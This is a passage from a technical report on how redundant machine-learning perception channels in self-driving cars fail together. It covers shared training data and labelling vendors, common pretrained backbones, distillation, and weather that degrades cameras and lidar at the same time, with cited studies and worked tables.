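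The models were also wrong so often that about half of their joint errors would have occurred even if they had failed independently. These errors are the p² term in the formula at the start of this section, which a lower correlation does not affect. Safety channels should fail much less often, so correlation would matter more for them. If two detectors each missed 1% of pedestrians, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses from 0.37% to 0.27%. That is worthwhile, but the pair would still miss about 27 times as many pedestrians as independent detectors would.

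Individual pairs differed far more than the family averages did. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the models and the dataset. Knowing that two models come from different families therefore does not replace testing the pair.

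## Tracing shared training data, annotation rules and labelling vendors

Shared data or labels can give two networks the same fault, as with the crouching child, and the same mistake in the test data can hide that fault. An analyst therefore has to look for the fault in the data and in the records of how people made them.

### Cases that neither dataset contains

If neither team recorded anyone using a wheelchair at night, both networks have to extrapolate from other people and may miss a wheelchair user. They are probably less likely to fail together than networks that learned the same wrong label, because nothing in their training pushes them towards the same answer.

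Gaps in training data depend on where and when teams record. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). One said that most datasets show sunny conditions. Another had used a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams. Two teams using that list could record in different European cities and still have no labelled trams.

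The way teams choose additional data can leave gaps in the training set unfilled. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) report in *Automotive Perception Software Development* that some developers look for inputs on which their model is uncertain and collect more of those. This method misses inputs that the model gets wrong with confidence, such as a wheelchair user classified as street furniture. If both teams use the same model to choose recordings, they may overlook the same cases.

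The only evidence of this mechanism is missing examples, so the analyst has to decide in advance what to count. Counting each dataset's examples by type of road user, posture, light and region will show which combinations are missing from both. No agreed measure of variety exists for judging when the counts are good enough. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees wondered how to tell whether a dataset had enough variety among the children in it, as well as enough children.

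### Wrong labels that both networks learn

Labelling mistakes do the most damage when annotators repeat them. If annotators leave 1 in 20 crouching people unlabelled at random, a network can still learn from the other 19. If they leave nearly all of them unlabelled, the network learns to treat crouching people as background. Two networks that learned this from similar labels will tend to make the same confident error, even on their own training images, whereas they are more likely to be unsure or to disagree on a case that neither has seen.

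In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public datasets to measure how often such mistakes occur. Two of the datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. Annotators marked every object they could find over three rounds, then drew boxes around them. At least 11 people judged what each box contained. The table gives the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of original labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have new labels with an estimated probability of at least 0.8 of being right.

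| Dataset and objects counted | No box | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear only | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear only | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

KITTI has far more missing boxes than Cityscapes when all objects are counted, but fewer when only clear ones are counted. A label-error rate therefore means little without the size limit used to calculate it. Even the lowest rate of missing boxes, 2.4%, is large for a channel that should miss no more than 1% of pedestrians.

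Wrong class labels are rare in both datasets, so an analyst should look first for unlabelled objects. The missing objects were mostly small, partly hidden or in dense groups, so the mistakes followed a pattern that networks could learn. The totals do not show how consistently annotators left out any particular kind of person, and this consistency matters more for joint failures than the overall rate of omissions.

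### Rules that leave people out

An annotation rule can exclude a case from the labels without anyone making a mistake. Suppose annotators must ignore people who are more than 80% hidden. A child about to step out between parked cars may be more than 80% hidden while an approaching car still has time to stop. Two vendors who follow the rule correctly will both leave the child unlabelled, and an audit that checks the labels against the rule will not detect the omission.

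If an annotation rule sets a numerical limit on box height or on how much of the person is hidden, the analyst can find it by plotting the number of labels against that measure, because the count drops to zero at the limit. Comparing the two teams' written rules clause by clause is quicker, if the teams kept them.

KITTI's pedestrian labels give some idea of how many objects an annotation rule can leave unlabelled. Its annotators marked some regions as "don't care" and did not label the objects inside them. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 454 unlabelled pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. Of these, 228 were outside the "don't care" regions and are probably mistakes. The other 226 were inside them, so the rule accounts for about half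 of the missing labels.

Between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had no box or a badly placed one, depending on the size limit, how these regions were treated and the certainty required. In the 18% estimate, 97 of the 206 faulty cases had no box, and the rest had misplaced boxes, which are less likely to teach a network to ignore people.

A minimum height in pixels matters less than a limit on how much of a person is hidden, which can exclude someone a few metres ahead. With KITTI's camera, an adult 25 pixels tall is roughly 50 metres away, so a height limit mostly excludes people whom the camera will capture again from closer.

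Vague rules can have a similar effect. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), which appears to draw on the same interviews as the other paper by Saeeda and colleagues, gives the example of uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Two teams that have never spoken could settle this the same way, and comparing their written rules would not reveal it.

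### One vendor or automatic labeller for both teams

If two teams hire the same labelling vendor, they share its annotators, training material and habits, even if each team supplies its own annotation rules. Hiring separate vendors helps less if both vendors use the same subcontractor.

Vendors often speed up the work with a pre-labelling model, which draws boxes for people to correct. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that annotators had trusted such tools too much and simply approved their labels. Penquitt and colleagues measured a related bias by asking annotators about the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the average probability given to that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6 for Cityscapes, but did not raise it for KITTI. The bias may therefore be modest in street scenes, but when the model misses a pedestrian,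 the annotator has to notice that a box is missing, which is probably harder than rejecting a wrong one.

Channels that use different sensors can also share labels. One interviewee described projecting labels from lidar data onto camera images, where they sometimes failed to capture the object correctly. If a pedestrian reflects too few laser points for annotators to notice, a camera network trained on the projected labels will learn from the same omission as the lidar network.

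A shared vendor may leave errors that cluster by batch, date or annotator. If the datasets shared a pre-labelling model, the analyst can rerun it on a sample of images. If the model misses the same people left unlabelled in both datasets, it is a likely coupling factor. The vendor's logs may record how many of the model's boxes annotators accepted without changes.

Buyers often cannot see this much of the process. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies and reported that firms lacked a clear way to measure annotation quality, and that some had to judge a supplier by its own description of its process. An interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study said that a carmaker's instructions could be incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. Another interviewee mentioned guidelines 140 pages long.

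Practitioners at a workshop held by Heyn and colleagues ranked inconsistent annotation as the most pressing labelling problem, while none voted for pixel precision. One engineer described hundreds of annotators interpreting the same specification differently. This is a serious fault in a single channel, but a misreading that every annotator shares is worse for redundant channels, because it enters both datasets and no disagreement reveals it. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right, just as agreement between two networks is weak evidence that their outputs are right.

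### How the test labels hide the fault

Suppose a test includes 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom are crouching. The annotators did not label crouching people in either the training or the test data, and both channels miss all 200. Each channel also misses 98 of the other 9,800, including 10 that both miss.

| | According to the test labels | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 9,800 | 10,000 |
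| Missed by each channel | 98 | 298 |
| Missed by both channels | 10 | 210 |
| Joint miss rate | 0.10% | 2.1% |
| Share of one channel's misses that the other also makes | 10% | 70% |

The true joint miss rate is about 20 times the measured one. More test data labelled the same way would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct the error.

The test would also penalise a channel that had learned from better labels. If that channel detected all 200 crouching people, the test would count 200 false alarms against it. A team might then reject the channel or, worse, use its "false alarms" as extra training examples of background. Either step would remove the independence the system needed. If the annotators had instead marked the crouching people as "don't care", evaluators would normally ignore the detections, and neither channel's score would change.

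Penquitt and colleagues' new KITTI labels had a similar effect on the scores of real detectors. The table gives the detectors' average precision, out of 100.

| Detector | Original KITTI labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L, trained on KITTI | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on KITTI | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO, general-purpose | 29.2 | 39.4 |
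| YOLO-World, general-purpose | 19.9 | 24.4 |

All three detectors trained on KITTI scored more than twice as high as Grounding DINO on the original labels, but Grounding DINO scored higher than any of them on the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that some of its apparent false alarms were real objects that had not been labelled.

Much of the drop probably comes from small objects, "don't care" regions and different ways of drawing boxes, so it does not mean the trained detectors miss most nearby pedestrians. The study also did not count joint failures. On Cityscapes, where the original labels were more complete, all six detectors scored slightly to moderately higher on the new labels.

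Measures designed for redundant detectors have the same weakness. Nagao and Machida's coverage and certainty scores count errors against the test labels, so a pedestrian missing from those labels does not count as a shared miss.

### What data-diversification experiments tested

Splitting one dataset leaves its repeated labelling mistakes in both halves, and it may not make the combined output more accurate. Doran trained two copies of a digit-reading network on separate halves of 60,000 images. On 10,000 test images, the copies made 58 and 44 errors. Their combined output made 43, about the same as the 42 made by a single network trained on all the images.

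"Data diversification" can also mean varying the input rather than the training data. Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba studies systems that combine several image classifiers, including three-version systems. KAKEN's grant report on this work, the *2022 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, describes altering images before the network reads them. The group chose the alterations by measuring how much they changed the activity of the network's units.

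In one example on the Laboratory for System Dependability's web page, *N-version Machine Learning System*, three different kinds of model classified 980 handwritten zeros, and only two were misclassified by all three. In another, one network classified original, noisy and slightly rotated images, and it misclassified only one zero in every form. Machida (2019) likewise varied algorithms and architectures and used altered inputs. The web page also lists different training sets as a source of diversity, but its examples do not test them.

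Altering the input takes far fewer resources than building a second network, and it may correct errors that depend on small details of an image. It cannot correct a labelling fault, because the same network processes every version of the image. If the network learned to ignore crouching children, rotating the image by a few degrees is unlikely to help.

### Building the provenance table

A provenance table records where each channel's data and labels came from. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) includes a dataset safety analysis in the dataset life cycle, and such a table can be part of that analysis. The entries below are invented.

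| Item | Camera channel | Lidar channel | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Own test cars and a public dataset | Own test cars | Some of the same drives |
| Collection region | Germany, summer | Germany and Sweden, all year | German summer roads |
| Annotation rules | Version 3.1 | Version 2.4 | Both ignore people more than 80% hidden |
| Labelling vendor | Vendor X | Vendor Y, with X as subcontractor | Some of X's annotators |
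| Pre-labelling model | Vendor X's model | Unknown | Treat as shared |
| Deduplication | Within the dataset | Within the dataset | Nobody compared the two |

If the rules or vendors changed during the project, the table needs an entry for every batch of data. It needs the same entries for the test data, because separating the channels helps little if the test labels repeat the faults of either channel. Some entries will be hard to fill in. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees could not trace which annotation version had caused which problem. An unknown entry should count as shared until someone finds the missing record.

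#### Measuring the overlap

The analyst next measures how much data the datasets share. File comparison finds exact copies, and image-similarity software finds near-copies, such as resized images. The analyst also needs recording times and locations, because two frames taken a second apart show nearly the same scene even if their files differ. Comparing whole driving sessions avoids counting such frames as separate data.

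The result should give the overlap as a fraction of each dataset. If one channel has a million images, the other has 200,000, and they share 150,000, the overlap is 15% of the first dataset but 75% of the second. Quoting only the 15% would hide how little separate data the second channel has.

Vendors can make the same mistakes on different images, so the overlap between their labelling errors must be measured separately. Before anyone trains a network, the analyst can have both vendors label the same sample under their usual rules and compare the results with independent labels. If one vendor misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, the other misses 60, and 30 of these are missed by both, the errors are coupled, because independent errors would coincide on only about 3.

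#### Relabelling a sample independently

The independent labels should come from people who have not seen the existing labels, the networks' outputs or either team's rules. These labellers should start from whole images, since a sample of existing boxes cannot contain a person whom everyone left out. If they label every visible person and record each person's height, posture and how much of them is hidden, the analyst can later apply each team's rule and separate its effects from labelling mistakes.

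Careless relabelling can make labels worse. In the pedestrian study by Penquitt and colleagues, asking annotators only whether a box contained a pedestrian introduced several hundred errors. Asking separately whether it showed a real human and what the person was doing gave better results. The most careful procedure took about 104 seconds to draw each box and 125 to check it.

If 2% of pedestrians belong to a group that both teams left out, a random sample of 150 pedestrians has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the group makes up only 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000 pedestrians, which would take roughly 190 hours at those speeds. The smaller group still matters, because missing all of it would double the joint miss rate measured in the earlier example.

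Software can search for missing labels with less effort, but it should not replace the random sample. In one comparison, the detector Cascade R-CNN found 260 of 330 missing or misplaced pedestrian labels, and YOLOX found 186. A detector trained on the faulty labels is also least likely to find the people it learned to ignore from them. A general-purpose detector depends less on those labels. Penquitt and colleagues ranked Grounding DINO's unmatched detections by confidence and found 62% of the label errors in KITTI, but only 44% of those in Cityscapes.

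Finally, the analyst scores both channels against the new labels and recounts their joint misses. If both channels miss people whom the original test labels left out, that is direct evidence of a shared fault that the test did not reveal.

### What separate datasets still have in common

Two datasets with different sources, rules and vendors can still lack labels for the same objects, because people who are small or partly hidden are hard for any annotator to see. Even after the careful relabelling, reviewers estimated that 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes still had no label. A second independent group would probably overlook many of the same ones. Such objects are also likely to remain hard for every network, so some of the dependence that Eckhardt and Lee described will persist.

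Rare cases also tend to be rare in both datasets. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 100,000 uses a wheelchair at night and each team samples 50,000 pedestrians at random. Each dataset then has about a 61% chance of containing no such pedestrian, and there is about a 37% chance that both contain none. The datasets will be even less separate if both teams add the same public recordings.

Collecting more ordinary driving data closes such gaps slowly, so teams have to look for the rare cases deliberately. Some of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees simulated scenes that are hard to record in real traffic. If both teams use the same simulator, it belongs in the provenance table as another shared source, because both networks may learn from the same unrealistic pedestrians.

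## Tracing shared pretrained backbones

Two teams can keep their recordings, labels and annotation rules separate and still start from the same downloaded pretrained network, called a backbone. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and each team trains a smaller network, the head, to turn those features into its own output. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes a shift in driving perception from networks built for one task to general ones trained on vast datasets. According to *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024), pretraining such a network costs so much that providers usually release only one trained copy. Two teams that choose the same product therefore get the same weights.

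A product's name often doesn't show which backbone it uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general image networks from Meta. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes DA3, a depth-estimation model that contains DINOv2. *Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition* (2026) lists Gamba, Hunyuan3D 2.1 and SAM 3D, three models for reconstructing 3D shapes that also contain DINOv2. *S2Planner* (2026) builds a driving planner on DINOv3 and notes that the object detector DEIMv2 also uses DINOv3's features. A team could therefore buy a detector and a planner from different suppliers and get the same backbone in both.

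### How the backbone couples two channels

Suppose two channels share a backbone that produces nearly the same features for a crouching child as for a rubbish bin. The channels compute h_A(Φ(x)) and h_B(Φ(x)), where Φ(x) is the features of image x and h_A and h_B are the two heads. If two images have identical features, each head must give both images the same output, regardless of its training labels. Features rarely coincide exactly, but a head needs many labelled examples to learn a small difference, and crouching children are rare in most datasets.

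The fault may also lie in the head. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, separates errors in which a middle layer encoded the right answer from errors in which it did not. An analyst can adapt this by training a simple classifier on the backbone's features to tell crouching children from bins. If the classifier fails even with plenty of examples, the likely cause is the backbone, which both channels share. If it succeeds, the heads or their labels are more likely at fault.

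Teams often fine-tune the backbone, which means that they continue training its weights on their own images. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to show why this may leave old faults in place. One training step on an image x with label y changes the weights w by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\bigl(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\bigr)\,x,$$

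where η is the step size and σ turns a score into a probability. The change is always a multiple of x, so the weights keep their pretrained values in every direction that is absent from the new training images. Deep networks are not linear, but something similar seems to happen in them.

A shared backbone makes gaps in the training data more dangerous. If neither team recorded wheelchair users at night, neither team's fine-tuning corrects how the backbone processes such images, so the two networks are more likely to make the same mistake on them.

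### Whether inherited faults survive fine-tuning

Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and pretrained a network on the result. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused many errors if they had retrained only the last layer, and fewer if they had retrained the whole network. When they also added squares at random to the new training images, so that the squares were unrelated to the labels, retraining the whole network removed the fault, but retraining only the last layer did not.

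Faults that nobody planted can also survive fine-tuning. Networks trained on ImageNet associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls and a chain pattern with fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, which contains neither class, and found that overlaying these patterns on images changed the networks' predictions. The patterns did not have this effect on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

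Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They confirm that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but find that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct it, often with little loss of performance. A team can use this method against a fault it already knows about, but not against a blind spot that neither team has discovered.

Other early work found that sharing a backbone does not always increase joint failures. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested image models that judged whether people in photographs wore earrings or a necklace. They divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. This ratio was highest for networks trained from scratch, lower for heads on a frozen CLIP backbone, and lowest for fine-tuned CLIP networks. Bommasani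 and colleagues suspect that the networks trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one small dataset, and that CLIP's much larger training set helped the other models avoid this.

Their language experiments also suggest that the number of shared weights is a poor measure of coupling. An adaptation method that left 99.92% of the backbone's weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as full fine-tuning, which could change all of them. Heads on a completely frozen backbone gave a higher ratio.

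### Same weights, same images or same teacher

Two channels can share a backbone's exact weights. They can also have different weights learned from the same pretraining images, or one network may have learned from the other's outputs.

*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such cases on medical images. The tasks, such as outlining polyps and brain tumours, are only an analogy for driving. The researchers froze 17 public backbones, trained several simple heads on each, and scored how well each predicted outline overlapped the true one. They then measured how strongly the scores of two heads correlated across cases.

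| What two heads share | Correlation of scores, range over five tasks |
|---|---|
| The same backbone weights | 0.96–0.99 |
| The same family of backbones, with different weights | 0.40–0.75 |
| Neither | 0.19–0.65 |

All heads for a task learned from the same labelled images, and each had only one layer, so they could not differ much. Two teams with their own data and larger heads would probably see less correlation than the first row shows.

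Even backbones from different families did not fail independently. In a smaller pool of 11 backbones, Choi and colleagues counted roughly the worst-scoring third of results as failures. Failures correlated at 0.70 to 0.89 for pairs of heads on the same backbone or on two closely related ones, and at 0.12 to 0.53 for all other pairs.

When models outlined the optic cup, a structure in the eye, fine-tuning on the same images unexpectedly raised the average score correlation between different backbones from 0.31 when frozen to up to 0.66. Pairs with the same or closely related backbones stayed at about 0.87. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the influence of a backbone and strengthen that of the task data. A team that adds a second backbone but keeps the same training set may gain less independence than it expects.

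Separate pretraining on the same images gives only a little diversity. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that it produces better ensembles than varying only the fine-tuning. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023), Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues used five networks with the same architecture, each pretrained separately on ImageNet. Fine-tuning each of these and combining them gave about 4% to 8% fewer errors than combining five networks fine-tuned from a single pretrained network. These figures are for averaged predictions, so they do not measure how often all five networks failed together.

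#### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. A carmaker might run a large detector as its main channel and a distilled version of it on a cheaper processor as a backup. The backup would have its own architecture and weights but could still have learned the main channel's mistakes.

The two DINOv2 networks in Choi and colleagues' smaller pool learned from the same teacher. The published averages imply a score correlation between them of about 0.51 on the optic cup, compared with about 0.95 for pairs of heads on identical weights and 0.31 for other pairs. The two networks also share a training recipe, so the teacher may not explain all of the increase from 0.31 to 0.51.

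*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) comes from particle physics, where networks classify sprays of particles. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network did when trained without a teacher. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added. This complicates using the student as a backup channel for its teacher, because distillation makes the student more accurate overall but more likely to fail where the teacher does.

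*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), however, finds that students take on a disproportionate share of their teacher's wrong behaviour, and more of it when their training relies more on the teacher. The training figures may not reveal this, because a student can match its teacher ever more closely while its error on the real task stays the same (*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, 2026).

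A student model does not pick up every error its teacher makes. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied student language models that learn from a teacher's corrections to their own outputs. In one model family, students that already made a particular error in at least 0.11% of their outputs soon made it at least half as often as the teacher. A student that started without the error did not pick it up.

### Two agents on one model

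An experiment from August 2026, reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, includes the limiting case, in which the channels share every weight. Two AI agents handled retail and financial tasks one after the other, and fixed program code scored each agent's work. The first agent always ran the language model Mistral Small. The second ran either Mistral Small or one of two other models, with 6,000 tasks in each case.

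| Model of the second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Second fails, given that the first does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.92 |
| Weaker model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.97 |
| Similar failure rate, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.87 |

When both agents used the same model, the second failed on 2,177 of the 2,366 tasks that the first failed, a conditional failure probability of 0.92. As a backup, the second agent would have caught only 8% of the first agent's failures.

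Some of these joint failures may be cascades, because the second agent received the first one's output and a bad handover could have made it fail. But in one of the arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work, two agents on the same model both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, compared with 90% in the handover. Cascades therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

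### When a shared backbone leaves fewer joint failures

The best argument for sharing a backbone is that the strongest one available may make each channel much more reliable. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three driving planners on real street scenes that an image generator had altered to show, for example, heavy snow or motion blur. On unfamiliar appearances, the planners lost 5.8% to 10.1% of their driving score with their original backbones, but 0.7% to 1.0% with a frozen DINOv3.

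In a comparison with a smaller DINOv3, the planner lost less with a frozen backbone (2.2%) than with a fine-tuned one (7.5%). But full fine-tuning was what removed the yellow-square fault, so a team may have to choose between correcting an inherited fault and keeping the robustness it chose the backbone for.

Wang and colleagues did not count how often two planners failed on the same scene, and a lower average loss does not settle that question. If each of two channels fails with probability p, and c is the conditional failure probability, both fail with probability pc. A shared backbone leaves fewer joint failures than two different ones when

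$$p_{shared}\,c_{shared} < p_{different}\,c_{different}.$$

The values in the next table are invented.

| Design | Each channel misses | c | Both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different backbones, independent misses | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Different backbones, dependent misses | 1% | 0.4 | 40 |
| Shared backbone, equally strong | 1% | 0.8 | 80 |
| Shared backbone, twice as strong | 0.5% | 0.8 | 40 |
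| Shared backbone, over three times as strong | 0.3% | 0.8 | 24 |

If sharing a backbone doubles the conditional failure probability, a shared design is as safe as one with different backbones when its stronger backbone halves each channel's miss rate. To match two independent channels, the stronger backbone would have to cut that rate eightyfold, to 1 in 8,000. An analyst who wrongly assumes that different backbones fail independently will therefore reject some shared designs that are safer than the ones with different backbones.

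In Choi and colleagues' study, heads on the same or closely related backbones failed together 1.26 to 2.07 times as often as other pairs, depending on the task. To offset this, a shared backbone would have had to reduce each head's failures by 21% to 52%. But failures in that study were very common. If the same failure correlations applied to channels that miss 1% of demands, the ratio would be 1.5 to 5.3, and the required reduction would be 35% to 81%.

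Like the beta factor, c rises if a better backbone removes only misses the channels did not share, so the team has to remeasure c on the improved pair.

Designers can also pair a channel on the strong backbone with a weaker channel on a different backbone. This reduces joint misses if the weaker channel repeats fewer of the strong channel's misses than a second channel on the same backbone would. If the strong channel misses 50 of 10,000 pedestrians, a second channel on the same backbone also misses 40 of those 50 at c = 0.8. A weaker channel that misses 100 pedestrians overall, but only 20 of those 50, would halve the joint misses.

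In the agent experiment, two agents sharing one model had 2,177 joint failures. Replacing the second agent's model with one of similar quality reduced joint failures to 1,987, but replacing it with a weaker model raised them to 2,289.

### Checking for a common backbone

A lineage record lists every network that contributed to a channel, back to those that started from random weights. For each network, it gives the exact version, the pretraining images, any teacher, and the layers the team froze or retrained. For example, an entry for DA3 is incomplete unless the record also lists DINOv2, its pretrained backbone.

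Suppliers should declare the same facts. "Proprietary backbone" is not enough, because the supplier may have fine-tuned a public network and renamed it. As with data records, an unknown ancestor should count as shared until the supplier names it.

An analyst with access to the weights can check part of the declaration. Identical files prove that two backbones are the same, but a single step of fine-tuning changes the file, so different files don't rule out a shared backbone. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that blending the weights of two networks fine-tuned from one copy gave networks that were still accurate, which suggests a further test for two networks with the same architecture and task. If a blend of two suppliers' networks also works well, both probably started from the same pretrained weights. The test cannot detect distillation, because the student network has its own weights.

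Comparing errors can reveal shared backbones that are missing from the records. Kim and colleagues found that language models with a shared base architecture agree more on wrong answers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) proposes correlating the average errors of models fine-tuned from one foundation model. An average over a whole test set cannot show whether two channels miss the same pedestrian, so a safety analysis must compare errors on each demand.

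The most direct check is to retrain one channel on a different backbone, with the same data, labels and head, and recount the pedestrians that both channels miss. Retraining by itself changes which pedestrians a network misses, so the team also needs to retrain the channel on its old backbone as a control. The following counts, for 10,000 pedestrians, are invented.

| Version of channel B | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
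|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Retrained on the same backbone | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Retrained on a different backbone | 100 | 105 | 35 |

The change of backbone accounts for about 23 of the joint misses. The other 35 may come from shared labels or from pedestrians who are hard for any network to detect. Repeating the retraining several times shows how much the counts vary by chance. The new backbone should also be about as good as the old one, because a much stronger one would reduce joint misses even if its errors were just as dependent on channel A's.

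If replacing the shared backbone barely changes the number of joint misses, the backbone may not have been the main coupling between the channels, or the new backbone may miss the same inputs. Neither explanation means the channels are independent, so the team should report the remaining joint misses as well as the reduction.

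## Analysing weather, lighting and sensor degradation as common triggers

Two channels can have separate sensors, labels, backbones and processors and still meet the same fog. Suppose each misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, the misses are independent within each kind of weather, and 5% of encounters happen in fog. Each channel then misses about 0.6% of pedestrians overall, and both miss

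$$0.95 \times 0.001^2 + 0.05 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 5 in 10,000. That is some 14 times the 0.35 in 10,000 that independence would predict. The difference is Eckhardt and Lee's variance term, with weather as the source of difficulty. Fog produces 84% of each channel's misses and almost all of the joint ones.

As with the foggier and clearer regions compared earlier, the figures depend on how much fog a route has.

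| Encounters in fog | Each channel misses | Both miss, per 10,000 | Joint misses relative to independence | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1 | 26 times | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5 | 14 times | 0.08 |
| 20% | 2.1% | 20 | 4.6 times | 0.08 |
| 50% | 5.1% | 50 | 2.0 times | 0.05 |

Test teams often seek out bad weather, so the last row is a realistic test campaign. If a team found twice as many joint misses as independence predicts and applied that factor to a route with 5% fog, it would expect 0.7 joint misses per 10,000, when the correct figure is 5. Using the campaign's beta would give 3.5, which is closer but still too low. A beta quoted without its weather mix is therefore unreliable on any other route, but the miss rates for each condition can be reused if the route's fog resembles the fog in the test.

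### How each condition affects cameras, lidar and radar

Fog weakens light at a rate set by its extinction coefficient σ, which depends on droplet density. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, so σ = 3.912/V. In a camera image, the contrast of an object at distance r is multiplied by exp(−σr). A lidar pulse travels there and back, so its return is multiplied by exp(−2σr). If visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast but returns only 2% of the lidar signal it would return in clear air. Real detection ranges also depend on the sensor and the object, but the same droplets weaken both channels. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, much longer than fog droplets are wide, so they mostly pass through.

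*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies camera, lidar and radar faults by physical origin. The table draws mainly on this classification.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Low contrast | Shorter range, false returns from droplets | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens, low contrast | Shorter range, fewer points | Some loss in heavy rain, more if water coats the cover |
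| Snow | Covered lens, low contrast | False returns, covered window | Weaker signal if snow coats the cover |
| Low sun | Glare | Little effect | None |
| Darkness | Too little light | None | None |
| Dirt | Blurred or hidden areas | Blind areas | Weaker signal |
| Ageing | Damaged lens, dead pixels | Weaker laser, less sensitive detector | Lower amplifier gain, failed antenna elements |

Cameras and lidar degrade together in fog, rain and snow, but not in darkness or low sun. Radar shares few triggers with either, except buildup on the car that covers all the sensors.

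*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) described radar and camera errors as completely uncorrelated. It accepted that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argued that the camera would miss real objects while the lidar would report objects that aren't there. This is only partly right, because fog also shortens the lidar's range, making it miss objects too.

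Weather also affects the sensor's surface and the pedestrian. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) added droplets on the sensor and changes in the target's reflectivity to a model of lidar and radar. The extended model predicted the effects of rain and fog better than a standard model. A wet coat that reflects less could weaken both sensors' signals even if the sensors themselves were dry.

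Ageing alone rarely makes two sensors fail on the same demand, but it reduces each sensor's margin. A lidar with a weakened laser may pass every test in clear weather but stop detecting pedestrians in fog sooner than a new one would. Possenti and colleagues list several such combinations, including a cracked lens that lets in moisture. They derived these by combining single faults, so the list can guide testing but does not show how often the combinations occur.

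### Lidar and radar when weather blocks the camera

Most benchmarks report only the average accuracy of a system that fuses several sensors, not how often the sensors fail together. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) come closer to measuring joint failure in *RAF*. They tested detectors on K-Radar, a public dataset of Korean roads in varied weather, and grouped the recordings by how much of the camera image rain, fog or snow had blocked. No objects are visible in a fully blocked image, so a lidar–radar system's score on those recordings indicates how well the other sensors work when the camera has failed.

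The table gives average precision for cars seen from above, out of 100. L4DR and 3D-LRF are two existing lidar–radar systems.

| System | Camera clear | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with a camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with a camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with a camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
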